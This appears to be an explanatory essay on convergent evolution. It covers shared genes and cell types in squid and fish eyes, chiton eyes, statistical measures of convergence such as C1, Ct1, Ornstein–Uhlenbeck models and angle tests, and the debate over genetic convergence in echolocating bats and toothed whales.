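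Lineages can recruit a whole network of genes for a new purpose, as squid did for the lens. A fruit fly's leg develops from a flat disc of cells. Certain genes are active in concentric rings on the disc, and these rings later become the leg's segments, from hip to foot. Neal and colleagues found most of the same genes active in rings around the developing lens of a squid. Squid have a spare copy of one of these genes, *SP6-9*, and its activity in the lens-making cells may have brought in the rest.

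The control of the network has also changed. In the fly's leg, a signalling pathway called Wnt helps turn on the leg genes. When Neal and colleagues overactivated Wnt in squid embryos for 24 hours, just as the lens cells were beginning to form, no lens appeared, even after two days of recovery.

A squid's lens and a leg can share a network of genes without either having evolved from the other, or both from an earlier organ of the same kind. This does not prove that *Pax6* was recruited in the same way. But if *Pax6* was already active at the front of the head, where most eyes form, several lineages could have recruited it separately without much coincidence.

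### A switch and a shape

Even if Gehring is right that the common ancestor used *Pax6* to make a simple eye, squid and fish could still have evolved their camera eyes independently, provided that *Pax6* did not give those eyes their camera form.

Philosophers of biology call a cause specific if changing it in various ways changes the effect in corresponding ways. A radio's tuning dial is a specific cause of what you hear because each setting can bring in a different station, whereas the power button only turns the sound on or off. (This differs from the specificity of a trait, which means how detailed the trait is.) The distinction gives a stricter test of independence than looking for shared genes, and a fairer one than ignoring them. The test is to list the machinery that the lineages inherited in common and check, for each part, whether changing it in various ways changes the disputed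 feature in corresponding ways.

The mouse experiment comes close to such a test. Halder and colleagues triggered the extra eyes with a mouse's gene instead of a fly's, and the eyes still had facets. The form of the eye must therefore depend on the genes that *Pax6* turns on and on the tissue it acts in. Flies, nautilus, squid and fish all have *Pax6*, but flies have compound eyes and nautilus has a pinhole, so the gene alone cannot explain why, of the four, only squid and fish have camera eyes. In squid, *Pax6* isn't active in the cells that make the lens, according to *Pax-6 and eye development in invertebrates*.

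Other shared genes might cast more doubt on independence. Zhang and colleagues found that nautilus has lost a gene called *Nrl/Maf*, whose vertebrate relatives are central to forming the lens. They suspect that the pinhole eye degenerated from a more complex one. One missing gene in one animal is weak evidence, but if *Nrl/Maf* were specifically responsible for lenses in both squid and fish, the two lenses would be less independent than they look.

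The result also depends on how one describes the trait. Turning on *eyeless* in a fly's leg makes part of the leg develop into an eye. If the claim is that animals repeatedly evolved some pigmented, light-sensitive organ, *Pax6* is a specific cause of that trait, and sharing it counts against independence. Sharing it counts very little against independence if the claim is that they repeatedly evolved a camera eye.

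### Inherited cells

It may be better to compare cell types than whole eyes. The biologist Arendt proposed this in 2003, defining a cell type as a group of cells that develop under the same genes and do the same job. Vöcking and colleagues list exceptions on both sides of the traditional division, which associated ciliary receptors with vertebrates and their relatives, and rhabdomeric ones with insects, worms and molluscs. A marine worm, *Platynereis*, has ciliary receptors in its brain. Some nerve cells in our retinas contain melanopsin, a rhabdomeric-family opsin that helps set the body clock. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor had both types of receptor, and that squid and fish came to rely on different ones for vision.

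A study of bobtail squid suggests that the inheritance may go further. In *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured which genes were active in each of 98,537 squid cells and compared them with cells from vertebrates and arthropods. They suggest that the eye of the ancestor of all bilaterians (animals with matching left and right sides) may already have had two types of photoreceptor and two populations of nerve cells. If so, squid and vertebrates also inherited a starting point for processing the signal.

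But similar gene activity is only indirect evidence of ancestry, for the reason the squid's lens illustrates. Gavriouchkina and colleagues also found many features unique to cephalopods. Duplicated genes found only in cephalopods probably contributed to the variety of cells in the optic lobe. The lobe's outer layer sends a chemical signal back to the retina, which supports the idea that this layer does the same job as a vertebrate's inner retina, whether or not their cells share an ancestry.

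The vertebrate retina contains descendants of both receptor types. Rods and cones are ciliary, but several of the nerve cells behind them, including the ganglion cells that send signals to the brain, seem to descend from rhabdomeric receptors. In other bilaterians, rhabdomeric cells dominate the paired eyes at the sides of the head, and ciliary cells sit in the middle. To explain this difference, Kafetzis, Bok, Baden and Nilsson (2026) propose in *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* that an ancestor of the vertebrates began burrowing and filtering food from the water, and lost its paired eyes. It kept a single light-sensitive organ on top of the head, containing both cell types. In their account, when its descendants began to swim, parts of this organ moved to the sides and became the retinas, while the rest became the pineal gland. Bipolar cells, which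 connect the rods and cones to the ganglion cells, joined the two older circuits.

If this is right, the paired eyes of fish and squid are independent in a stronger sense than anatomists had claimed. A squid's eyes could descend from the paired eyes of their common ancestor, but a fish's could not, because the fish's ancestors had lost those eyes. Both animals would still have inherited the types of cell in their eyes from that ancestor.

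The proposal is new, though, and mostly reinterprets existing evidence. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who was not involved, told The New York Times (2026) that "the jury is still out". He suggested comparing pineal gland and retina cells in many species, since the cells should show deep similarities if the two organs began as one. Baden's group has started making this comparison in zebrafish. Fossils complicate the story further, because some of the earliest known vertebrates, from 518 million years ago, seem to have had a second pair of eyes with lenses on top of the head.

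### Chitons and the number of slits

Chitons, molluscs with eight overlapping shell plates, are the best example of an inherited feature that does seem to influence the form of an eye. All chitons have aesthetes, microscopic sense organs in the plates that can detect light but not form an image. Varney, Speiser and colleagues reconstructed the chiton family tree in *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems* (2024) and found that visual systems had evolved four times from lineages with only aesthetes. Two lineages have hundreds of shell eyes, each with a lens made of shell material, while the other two have thousands of smaller eyespots, clusters of receptors under clear patches of shell. Models and behavioural experiments indicate that both systems provide spatial vision.

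Whether a lineage has shell eyes or eyespots correlates with the number of slits in its front shell plate, through which nerves leave the shell. Most species with shell eyes have ten slits or fewer, while all the species with eyespots that Varney and colleagues examined have at least 14. In the genus *Chiton*, the extra slits seem to have evolved before the eyespots. Its close relatives have 13 to 16 slits but no eyespots, and the ancestor they share with *Chiton* probably had 12 or 13, up from eight or nine earlier. That ancestor had no eyespots either, so the slits cannot have multiplied to serve them.

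Varney and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that an earlier event limits what a lineage can evolve later. The environment probably doesn't explain the difference, since chitons with each of these sense organs can live on the same rock. The four visual systems are also young enough to study in this way. They all arose within roughly the past 260 million years, whereas vertebrate camera eyes are at least 500 million years old.

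Four origins are still very few. If two of the four lineages had acquired eyespots at random, there would have been a one in six chance that they were the two with the most slits. In the other eyespot lineage, every species examined so far appears to have eyespots, so nobody can check whether the slits came first there too. The account is persuasive because it also makes mechanical sense, as thousands of eyespots presumably need many exits for their nerves.

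The repetition within each type is therefore weak evidence that the task forces the structure. Shell eyes evolved twice, but both times from the same kind of aesthete, in animals with a similar number of slits. Powell and Mariscal would call this kind of repetition Gouldian.

### Independence layer by layer

Whether squid and fish evolved their eyes separately depends on which part of the eye is compared. *The new biology* states that "some parts of eyes are homologous and some parts are not". *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (Nilsson, 2009) similarly finds that light-sensing systems share many components but that clear-cut homologies between the systems are rare. On present evidence, the parts divide roughly as follows.

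| Part of the eye | Independent in squid and fish? |
|---|---|
| Opsins | No, they belong to one inherited family |
| Photoreceptor cells | Probably not, though each lineage came to see with a different type |
| *Pax6* and its partner genes | Not as genes, but their role in eyes may be inherited or recruited |
| A simple eye with receptors and pigment | Unresolved, and less likely to be shared if the median-eye proposal is right |
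| Nerve cells that process the image | Partly, since some populations may be inherited |
| Tissue and direction of the retina | Yes |
| Lens | Yes, in its main proteins and the way it forms |

Squid and fish can therefore count as two cases of the camera eye. Deep homology shows at most that their eyes began with some of the same parts. The inherited parts themselves, however, are not independent cases. Animal eyes generally rely on opsins, but animals inherited opsins from a common ancestor, so all those eyes count as only one case of opsin use and are hardly evidence that seeing requires opsins.

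## Measuring similarity of form against chance

Two separate lineages can come to look alike by chance, and a resemblance can also be weaker than it looks. The thylacine, an extinct marsupial predator also called the Tasmanian wolf, is a standard example of convergence with the wolf. But Rovinsky, Evans and Adams (2021), in *Functional ecological convergence between the thylacine and small prey-focused canids*, compared its skull with those of 56 other predatory mammals and found little support for the match. The skull was closer to those of African jackals and South American foxes, which mostly eat animals less than half their own weight.

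Judging similarity by eye is unreliable partly because it ignores evolutionary history. Close relatives look alike even when they live in different ways, and distant relatives sometimes evolve similar shapes by chance. Biologists therefore test whether species are more alike than ancestry and chance would explain.

### Trait space and random change

The test needs a family tree with dates and a set of measurements for each species. The measurements place each species at a point in a trait space, which has one dimension per trait. If species A has measurements a₁ to aₙ and species B has b₁ to bₙ, the distance between them is √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²].

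To measure shape, biologists usually mark the same anatomical points on every specimen, then shift, rotate and rescale the sets of points until they line up as closely as possible. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the shapes vary most. Davis, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *There may be many ways to be an herbivorous fish*, marked 17 points on photographs of fish from a group that includes grunters and sea chubs. Four directions, the first running from deep-bodied to slender, accounted for 73% of the variation.

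The test also requires the shapes of the ancestors, which are seldom known from fossils. Biologists estimate them from the shapes of the descendants, a technique called ancestral state reconstruction. Revell (2024) reviews how to do this for traits that vary continuously, such as length, under Brownian motion, a model in which a trait is as likely to increase as to decrease at any moment, whatever its current value.

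Under Brownian motion, the change in a trait over time t has mean zero and variance σ²t, where σ² is the rate of random change. Two species that separated t years ago have changed independently since then, so the difference between them has variance 2σ²t. The typical difference therefore grows with the square root of time, so species that have been apart four times as long typically differ about twice as much.

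Brownian motion also serves as the usual null model, because it has no tendency to bring lineages together. A computer runs random traits along the branches of the real tree many times over, and the researchers check how often the simulated species come out as alike as the real ones. (Gene sequences change in discrete steps and need null models of their own.)

Random change can produce much convergence. Stayton's *Is convergence surprising?* compared simulated Brownian evolution with measurements of real lizard skulls, including those of plant-eating lizards thought to have converged. The simulations could generate as much convergence as the real skulls showed.

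The number of matches to expect by chance depends on the number of species and traits. Suppose 100 species are all equally distant relatives, and that two of them match in a trait if they differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of such differences. Each pair has an 8% chance of matching in one trait. There are 4,950 pairs, so about 390 will match. If a pair has to match in three independent traits, only two or three pairs will. But a biologist who measures ten traits can choose three of them in 120 ways, and so can expect to find about 300 matches. Measuring more traits makes a resemblance more impressive only if the comparison includes all of them.

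### How much of the gap has closed

Stayton (2015), in *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution*, proposed a measure that compares the distance between two species with the greatest distance between their lineages:

C₁ = 1 − D_tip/D_max

D_tip is the distance between the two species, which sit at the tips of the tree. D_max is the greatest distance between any two members of their lineages, including ancestors. C₁ is 0 if the species are as far apart as their lineages ever were, 0.5 if they are half that far apart and 1 if they are identical. *Convergent evolution in toothed whale cochleae* describes three companion measures. C₂ is the distance closed, D_max − D_tip. C₃ is C₂ divided by the total evolution in the group that contains both species, and C₄ is C₂ divided by the total for the whole tree.

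Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, called the method "elegantly simple" and repeated Stayton's point that C₁ should be conservative when it relies on reconstructed ancestors, because these are less extreme than living species. But in 2024 Grossnickle and colleagues tested the C-measures on simulated data and found that the measures often classify diverging lineages as convergent.

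For example, two lineages start from a shared ancestor with a value of 0 on a single trait. Halfway to the present they have reached 5 and 6, and today they are at 10 and 12. The gap has grown from 0 to 1 to 2, so the lineages have never converged. But D_max can be the distance between members that lived at different times. Here it is 12, the distance from the species now at 12 to the shared ancestor at 0, so C₁ = 1 − 2/12 = 0.83, which looks like strong convergence.

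Species with extreme forms are most at risk of being wrongly scored as convergent because they lie far from their own ancestors. That distance inflates D_max, and therefore the score, even if neither lineage has moved towards the other. Brownian simulations seldom produce such extreme forms, so the inflated score may also look significant.

Grossnickle and colleagues corrected the measure by comparing the lineages only at the same moment:

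Ct₁ = 1 − D_tip/D_max.t

Here D_max.t is the greatest distance between the two lineages at any one earlier time. In the example it is 1, so Ct₁ = 1 − 2/1 = −1. A negative score means the species are farther apart now than their lineages were at any earlier point measured.

The software package convevol, which calculates both versions, comes with an artificial data set for practice. It contains 11 species, in three separate groups, whose traits evolved by simulation. Four of their six traits moved towards a shared target and the other two drifted. In all the other species on the tree, every trait drifted. Comparing each of the 11 species with those in the other two groups gives 36 pairs. (Comparisons within a group would prove little, since its members may have inherited their shared way of life.)

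For each pair, the program goes back through the branching points in both lineages and estimates how far apart the lineages were at each of those times. For the first pair the greatest distance was 12.63, and the two species are now 4.98 apart:

Ct₁ = 1 − (4.98/12.63) = 0.61

The pair has closed 61% of the gap. To test whether chance could produce as much convergence, the program simulates the traits under Brownian motion on the same tree and recalculates Ct₁ for the same species. It repeats this many times to build a null distribution, and the p-value is the share of simulated scores at least as high as the real one. The practice example uses only 25 simulations to save time, so it cannot establish a p-value much below 1 in 25. In these simulations the lineages generally drifted apart, whereas in the data set they moved apart and then sharply together. The overall result was significant,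 as expected, because the data were built to converge.

Even this measure can count some differences in timing as convergence. If one lineage starts evolving towards the target form before the other, the gap between them widens, then closes when the second lineage follows. In one pair, much of the greatest gap opened only after the first lineage had started. A more conservative version takes the greatest distance only from before the older of the two converging groups arose. One of the three groups could not be scored this way, because its history had no early enough point for comparison. The scores for the other two groups were lower, but still positive and significant.

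Ct₁ works best for lineages of similar age, such as living species. It is less suitable for comparing a dolphin with an ichthyosaur, because ichthyosaurs died out before whales evolved.

Biologists still use both versions. *Evolutionary Stability of the Shark Snout* (2026) reports a Ct₁ of 0.608 for the underside of the snout in wobbegongs and angel sharks. Almost none of its 1,000 Brownian simulations scored as high. *Rapid floral syndrome convergence in Penstemon through independent genetic variation* (2026) uses the original C₁ for flowers adapted to hummingbirds. That result may well be right, but it is worth recalculating with Ct₁ if those flowers have extreme shapes for their genus.

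### Shared optima, angles and focal groups

Some biologists model the pull towards a shared form directly. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model adds such a pull to Brownian motion:

dX = α(θ − X)dt + σdB

X is the trait, θ is its optimum, and σdB is the random part. The trait approaches the optimum faster when α is larger. If α is zero, the model reduces to Brownian motion. On average, a lineage covers half the distance to the optimum in time ln 2/α.

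Ingram and Mahler, in *SURFACE* (2013), describe a program that uses this model to find convergence without being told which species may have converged. It starts with one optimum for the whole tree and adds new optima on particular branches, as long as each one improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. It then tries merging the optima, and if distant branches fit about as well with one optimum as with two, it counts them as convergent. This avoids picking species because they look alike and then testing whether they look alike. But the program can also find shared optima in random data, so Ingram and Mahler recommend comparing the result with simulations. The method also assumes that the traits evolve independently, with the same α and σ across the whole tree.

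An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model with a single optimum for all species is a useful second null model because it keeps traits within limits. Suppose lineages cover half the distance to the optimum in 10 million years. Two species that split 100 million years ago will then typically differ by only about a quarter as much as they would under Brownian motion with the same σ. Lineages that merely share a limit on size, for example, could therefore look convergent in a test against Brownian motion.

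Castiglione, Serio and colleagues (2019), in *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data*, measure direction instead of distance. Their function, search.conv, represents each species by an arrow from the origin of trait space, which for shape data is the average shape. The angle between arrows A and B is

angle = arccos(A·B / |A||B|)

An angle near 0° means the species differ from the average in the same way, and one near 180° means they differ in opposite ways. Because distant relatives have had longer to diverge, the function divides the angle by the evolutionary time between the species before comparing it with random pairings on the same tree. In simulations, it detected 95% of convergent cases and gave false alarms in 4–6% of tests.

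The method assumes that two species are alike if they differ from the average in the same direction, so a slightly elongated skull and an enormously elongated one could have an angle of zero between them. This method, too, favors extreme forms. If two species are 2 units apart and each is 2 units from the average, the angle between them is 60°. If each is 10 units from the average, the same gap gives an angle of 11°. Grossnickle and colleagues found that every measure they tested depended on where the species lay in trait space, and that extreme forms were often more likely to score as strongly convergent.

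The Wheatsheaf index, which Arbuckle, Bennett and Speed introduced in 2014, is calculated for a group of species that share a way of life, such as diving mammals. It rises as the group's members become more like each other and less like other species, and it gives more weight to similarity between distant relatives. The index assumes that the group can sensibly be compared with the other species. Speed and Arbuckle point out that this assumption fails for camera eyes, because an animal without a camera eye has nothing to measure. One could instead compare camera-eyed animals that live in dim light with other camera-eyed animals, but that would answer a different question.

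The index can also be high when nothing has converged. If the group kept an ancestral form while all the other species changed, its members will be both alike and distinctive. Speed and Arbuckle accept Stayton's criticism on this point and advise biologists always to look at the reconstructed ancestors as well as the score.

### When the methods disagree

Davis and colleagues applied several of these methods to their fish, in which plant-eating has evolved repeatedly. Of the body-shape models they compared, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model with a separate optimum for plant-eaters received almost all the statistical support. Yet Ct₁ for the plant-eaters was −0.056 (p = 0.25), so they had not converged. The average angle between them was 83°, close to a right angle. Some plant-eaters are slender with sharp snouts and others are deep-bodied, and their shapes overlap widely with those of fish that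 eat other things.

Grossnickle and colleagues had found the same problem in simulations. When they assigned species of different shapes to one optimum, the resulting model often fit better than simpler ones. Comparing models shows only which of them fits best, and the best-fitting model can assign one optimum to species that are not alike.

Even the angle test's result for the fish depended on whether Davis and colleagues allowed for the time between the species. The average angle of 83° was smaller than expected by chance without that adjustment (p = 0.008), but not with it (p = 1.00).

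The evidence for intestines was much more consistent. Plant-eaters had longer intestines for their size than the other fish. A program similar to SURFACE found 14 shifts in intestinal length, 13 of them towards optima that other lineages shared. This was more convergence than either null model produced. Under a stricter criterion, the program found only five shifts and one shared optimum. The number of convergent events is therefore uncertain, but there was some convergence under both criteria.

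Comparing the thylacine's skull with the wolf's also gave mixed results. The C₁ of 0.20 was not significant (p = 0.14), but the angle of 44° was (p = 0.004). The side-striped jackal's skull was more similar to the thylacine's on both measures, with a C₁ of 0.54 and an angle of 35°. Most of that similarity is in the face. For the braincase alone, the jackal's C₁ falls to 0.20 and the angle widens to 116°.

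The exact p-values call for some caution. Rovinsky and colleagues chose their candidates because the candidates' skulls grouped with the thylacine's, which makes significant results easier to get, and they used the original C₁. The contrast between jackal and wolf is more reliable, since both were chosen in the same way.

Some mixed results reflect the animals themselves. *Data from: Incomplete convergence of gliding-mammal skeletons* describes six groups of gliding mammals, all with longer and more slender limbs than climbers that do not glide. But three of the groups, all marsupials, have diverged in shape from one another. The six groups converged in the sense of changing in the same direction, but not in the sense of reaching a single shape.

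### Choices and warning signs

Most of these problems come from choices that biologists make before they calculate anything.

| Choice | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Which species to compare | The same measurements were used to pick the species and to test them |
| Which traits to include | The result depends on a few traits chosen afterwards |
| Which tree and ancestors to use | Another plausible tree, or a fossil ancestor, changes the result |
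| Where to measure the greatest gap | The gap opened after one lineage had begun to change |
| Which measure to use | C₁ is high but Ct₁ is near zero or negative |
| Which null model to use | The result is significant against Brownian motion but not against a model with limits |
| How to read the score | The p-value is small but so is the effect |
| How to interpret a distinctive group | Its members kept an ancestral form while other species changed |

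Davis and colleagues found a statistically significant but negligible effect in fish. Their version of C₄ for body shape was only 0.001 (p = 0.01). They also repeated their main analyses on eight versions of the family tree, which is a good way to check whether a result depends on a particular version.

### Pattern and process

Biologists disagree about whether similarity alone should count as convergence. Pattern-based definitions include any similarity that evolved independently. Process-based definitions also require a particular cause, usually adaptation to similar conditions. Stayton recommends a pattern-based definition, because including a cause may lead researchers to overlook other causes or to assume that the one in the definition was at work.

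Process-based methods also have advantages. Ingram and Mahler treat convergence as several lineages reaching the same adaptive peak, and their model estimates when each lineage shifted and how quickly it adapted. This is useful if adaptation is already a reasonable assumption. But the pattern-based definition is better for testing whether a task forces a structure, because the process-based definition already assumes selection.

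*What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015) argues that, without null models, even a long list of examples may not show that convergence is ubiquitous.

A significant score means that the null model would rarely produce such a close resemblance. It does not show that selection caused the resemblance, which could also come from developmental bias, as with the salamanders' toes. Fitting an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model doesn't identify the cause either, because the equation describes a pull towards a value without specifying what produces that pull.

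A significant score also does not show that the structure is necessary. Physiology, not the score, gives good reason to think that selection lengthened the intestines of plant-eating fish, since plants are hard to digest and a longer intestine allows more time. Yet *Helotes*, a specialised plant-eater, can have an intestine as short as one and a half times its body length, while some other plant-eaters in the group have intestines at least five times theirs.

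## Testing for convergence in genes: echolocating bats and whales

Toothed whales (dolphins, sperm whales and their relatives) and most bats echolocate, finding their way by the echoes of calls mostly too high-pitched for humans to hear. Biologists agree that the two groups evolved this ability separately, but since 2010 they have argued about whether it arose through the same changes in the same genes.

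A match is easier to define in proteins than in skulls, because a protein is a chain of amino acids and two species either have the same amino acid at a given position or they don't. But there are only 20 amino acids, and mammals have thousands of proteins, so chance alone produces many exact matches. Much of the dispute over echolocation has been about which null model should replace Brownian motion for genes.

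### The motor protein prestin

The mammalian inner ear amplifies sound. When sound reaches sensory cells called outer hair cells, the voltage across their membranes rises and falls, and the cells shorten and lengthen in time with it. This movement strengthens the vibration. Prestin, the protein that moves the cells, turns voltage directly into movement, so it acts several orders of magnitude faster than proteins driven by enzymes, according to *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*. Experiments on mice without prestin suggest that it makes hearing about 100 times more sensitive.

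Prestin was an obvious gene to examine, because an animal that hunts by ultrasound presumably needs an amplifier that works at very high frequencies. The Scientist's *Sonar links bats and whales* (2010) reported that two groups had independently compared prestin across mammals. A family tree built from one protein usually comes close to the real one, because relatives inherit similar sequences. The prestin tree instead grouped dolphins with echolocating bats, although dolphins are much more closely related to cows. A wrong tree is only a hint of convergence. Allard and Kumar point out in *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* (2026) that a tree can be wrong for other reasons, and that sequences can converge without distorting the tree.

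To find out whether the matching amino acids do anything, researchers put prestin genes into cultured human kidney cells and measure how much charge the protein moves as the voltage V changes. The total follows an S-shaped curve:

Q(V) = Qmax / (1 + exp[−α(V − V½)])

V½ is the voltage at which half the charge has moved. The quantity 1/α, measured in millivolts, is larger when the curve is shallower, which means that each molecule moves less charge. *Parallel sites implicate functional convergence of the hearing gene prestin among echolocating mammals* (2014) reported a raised 1/α in all the echolocating mammals tested, and attributed it to one substitution, N7T. (The notation means that threonine, T, has replaced asparagine, N, at position 7.)

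Liu, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic and functional evidence reveals molecular insights into the origin of echolocation*, also tested extinct versions of prestin. They estimated the sequences of ancestral whales from those of living species and synthesised the genes. The ancestor of toothed whales shared two substitutions, S392A and L497M, with echolocating bats. Liu and colleagues added both to the prestin of the common ancestor of toothed and baleen whales, and reversed both in the prestin of the toothed-whale ancestor.

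| Prestin tested | 1/α (mV) |
|---|---|
| Cow | 34.1 |
| Fin whale, which does not echolocate | 38.2 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 48.5 |
| Ancestor of all whales | 38.1 |
| The same, with both substitutions added | 48.7 |
| Ancestor of toothed whales | 54.2 |
| The same, with both substitutions reversed | 42.0 |

Adding the two substitutions closes about two-thirds of the gap between the ancestors, and reversing them removes about three-quarters of it, so something else in the protein must also contribute.

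The effect of a higher 1/α on hearing is much less clear. Across nine species, Liu and colleagues found that 1/α rose with the frequency the animal hears best (R = 0.77). After they allowed for how closely the species were related, the correlation fell to 0.34 and was no longer significant. *Functional Parameters of Prestin Are Not Correlated With the Best Hearing Frequency* compared prestin from humans, dogs, gerbils, bats and dolphins and found no significant relationship with the upper limit of hearing either. In those tests, bat and human prestin both moved more charge per molecule than dolphin prestin, which counts against the idea that bats and dolphins converged on moving less.

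The effect of a substitution also depends on the rest of the protein. *Enhancing prestin oligomerization for superior sonogenetics* (2026) describes using prestin to make cells respond to beams of ultrasound, which is different from hearing. N7T and a second substitution, N308S, had made mouse prestin more sensitive to ultrasound. But natural prestins from four echolocating bats, all with threonine at position 7, did not make the cells sensitive.

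The evidence that these matches are more than coincidence depends on the null model. One model used by Liu and colleagues assumes the same mix of amino acids at every position in prestin, and gives a probability of 0.0007 for the matches at positions 392 and 497. Another lets the mix differ between positions, as it does in real proteins, and gives 0.097. The experiments are good evidence that the substitutions change how prestin works, but they don't establish whether the substitutions spread because of selection for echolocation.

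### The genome-wide claim

In 2013 Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues, in *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, extended the search from a few hearing genes to 2,326 genes in 22 mammals. The species included four echolocating bats, two fruit bats that do not echolocate, and the bottlenose dolphin. Their method turned the surprise of the prestin tree into a score:

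1. For each position in each protein, calculate the probability of the observed amino acids on the accepted family tree.
2. Calculate it again on a false tree in which all the echolocators form a single group.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the second probability from that of the first.
4. Average the differences over the whole protein. A negative average favours the false tree.

For example, if the amino acids at one position have a probability of 0.001 on the accepted tree and 0.002 on the false one, the difference is ln 0.001 − ln 0.002 = −0.69.

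The average was negative for 392 genes when the false tree grouped the dolphin with the echolocating bats, and for 824 when it grouped only the echolocating bats together. Prestin ranked 22nd in its support for the dolphin tree, so the method detected the best-known case. The 21 genes linked to hearing also supported that tree more strongly than random sets of genes (P < 0.05). Parker and colleagues concluded that nearly 200 genes showed signs of convergence, often driven by selection, and that convergence in genes was much more widespread than biologists had recognised.

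They had simulated evolution without selection and reported that it could not explain the signal. David Pollock, an evolutionary biologist who had welcomed the prestin finding, was unconvinced. He told Science News that such simulations were "fundamentally incapable" of separating changes that enabled echolocation from changes with no noticeable effect (*Many genes in dolphins and bats evolved in the same way to allow echolocation*).

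### A cow in place of the dolphin

Zou and Zhang rejected the genome-wide claim in 2015, as did Thomas and Hahn in *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data*. Zhang had helped to discover the prestin match.

Thomas and Hahn objected that the score does not measure convergence. Convergent substitutions, in which two lineages change to the same amino acid, do favour the false tree, but so can changes to different amino acids at the same position, or scattered changes elsewhere on the tree. Thomas and Hahn looked for convergent substitutions in the 117 genes (the top 5%) that had given the dolphin tree the most support. Eleven genes had a convergent substitution shared by the dolphin and the echolocating bats of one suborder, and two had one shared by the dolphin and the echolocating bats of the other. No gene had one shared by the dolphin and both groups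 of bats.

The simulations were a problem too, because they tend to predict too few chance matches. Many positions in a protein tolerate only a few amino acids. If a position could take any of the 20 with equal ease, two lineages that started with the same amino acid there and both changed would match one time in 19. If it could take only three, they would match half the time. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* (2023) explains that researchers had to revise an earlier test of protein convergence because it ignored these differences between positions and so produced false positives.

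Thomas and Hahn therefore used real animals as the null model. In 6,400 genes from nine mammals, they counted two kinds of change for every pair of species. Convergent changes led to the same amino acid at the same position, and divergent changes led to different ones. A pair whose proteins have changed a lot will have many of both, regardless of how the animals live. The two counts were closely related across pairs (R² = 0.88), so the number of convergent changes in a pair can be predicted from the number of divergent ones. The echolocating pair, the little brown bat (a microbat) and the dolphin, had no more convergent changes than predicted.

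The simplest comparison uses a cow in place of the dolphin. On the tree that Thomas and Hahn used, cows and dolphins are each other's closest relatives, so the bat has been separated from both for the same length of time.

| | Bat and dolphin | Bat and cow |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with a convergent change | 1,372 | 1,951 |
| Of these, genes with signs of positive selection in both lineages | 91 (6.6%) | 157 (8.0%) |
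| Sensory genes with a convergent change, out of 105 | 22 | 22 |

The bat shares more convergent genes with the cow, which does not echolocate, than with the dolphin. The bat-cow and bat-dolphin lists have 738 genes in common. If convergent changes fell on genes at random, about 418 genes would appear in both (6,400 × 21.4% × 30.5%). The excess is probably due to genes that change quickly in every lineage and so keep producing matches.

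Zou and Zhang had the same idea but kept Parker's score. When they grouped the bats with the cow instead of the dolphin, the scores had the same distribution as before. The same was true of 29 hearing-related proteins that had seemed rich in convergence. The original result had looked like adaptation to sonar only because nobody had run the calculation with an animal that lacks sonar in the dolphin's place.

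Two groups of bats share a genetic change without sharing a way of life. In *Parallel Amino Acid Deletions of Prestin Protein in Two Dramatically Divergent Bat Lineages*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared the hearing gene prestin in 60 mammals. They found the same three-letter deletion in Old World fruit bats, which generally don't echolocate, and in a distantly related group of bats that do. A biologist who knew only that both groups had this rare change might well have linked it to sonar.

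### How many background species to add

Removing the genes that also converged between the bat and the cow reduces the echolocators' list from 1,372 to 634. When Thomas and Hahn compared the list with those from all the other pairs, only 14 genes were convergent in the echolocators alone, and none had a known sensory role.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because with this many species the filter would remove almost any gene. Suppose there are 30 other pairs, and each has a convergent change in a fifth of all genes, independently of the rest. The chance that a gene has no convergent change in any of them is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. Even a gene that helped bats and dolphins to echolocate would nearly always have a convergent change in some other pair, perhaps at a different position and by chance. Background species are more useful for estimating the expected rate of convergence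 than for ruling out genes, because adding more of them improves the estimate without making the test stricter.

Of the 105 sensory genes, 22 had a convergent change in the comparison of bat and dolphin, and 22 did in the comparison of bat and cow, but the expected numbers differ. Between bat and dolphin, 21.4% of all genes had a convergent change, so about 22 sensory genes would be expected to have one. Between bat and cow, 30.5% of all genes did, so the expected number is 32. If sensory genes usually change less than others, the dolphin's total might include a few extra. Thomas and Hahn found no functional category over-represented among the 1,372 genes, but other researchers have since searched more thoroughly.

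### Where the convergent changes fall

Amir Marcovitz, Gill Bejerano and their co-workers accepted in 2019 that echolocators do not have more convergent changes than other mammals, but tested whether the changes were concentrated in genes for particular organs. According to Stanford Medicine's *Stanford scientists uncover genetic similarities among species* (2019), they looked for changes that echolocating bats and toothed whales shared but that their closer relatives, megabats (the Old World fruit bats) and cloven-hoofed mammals respectively, lacked. They then searched for these changes in more than 4,000 sets of genes, each tied to a tissue or organ. The most enriched set, with convergent changes in 18 genes, governs the development of the cochlear ganglion, the cluster of nerve cells that carries signals from the inner ear towards the brain. The same test on mammals that do not echolocate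 found no enriched set.

As another safeguard, they rejected any set that was also rich in divergent changes. Genes that an animal no longer needs, such as vision genes in moles, pick up changes of every kind, and some of those changes will match by chance.

Liu and colleagues found much the same pattern in 7,206 genes. They compared echolocating bats with the ancestor of toothed whales, and then with an equally distant lineage that does not echolocate.

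| Convergent : divergent changes | With toothed whales | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| All genes | 762 : 1,501 (0.51) | 877 : 1,853 (0.47) |
| 104 hearing-related genes | 34 : 31 (1.10) | 16 : 33 (0.48) |

The ratios for all genes do not differ significantly (P = 0.25), but those for the hearing genes do (P = 0.036). Both results can be true because the hearing genes contain only 34 of the 762 convergent changes, so even a doubling there hardly affects the total. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the ancestor of all whales, which probably could not hear ultrasound, the excess in hearing genes disappeared.

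These tests support a much smaller claim than the one Parker and colleagues made. There seems to be some convergence in genes for hearing, but it is not widespread across the genome.

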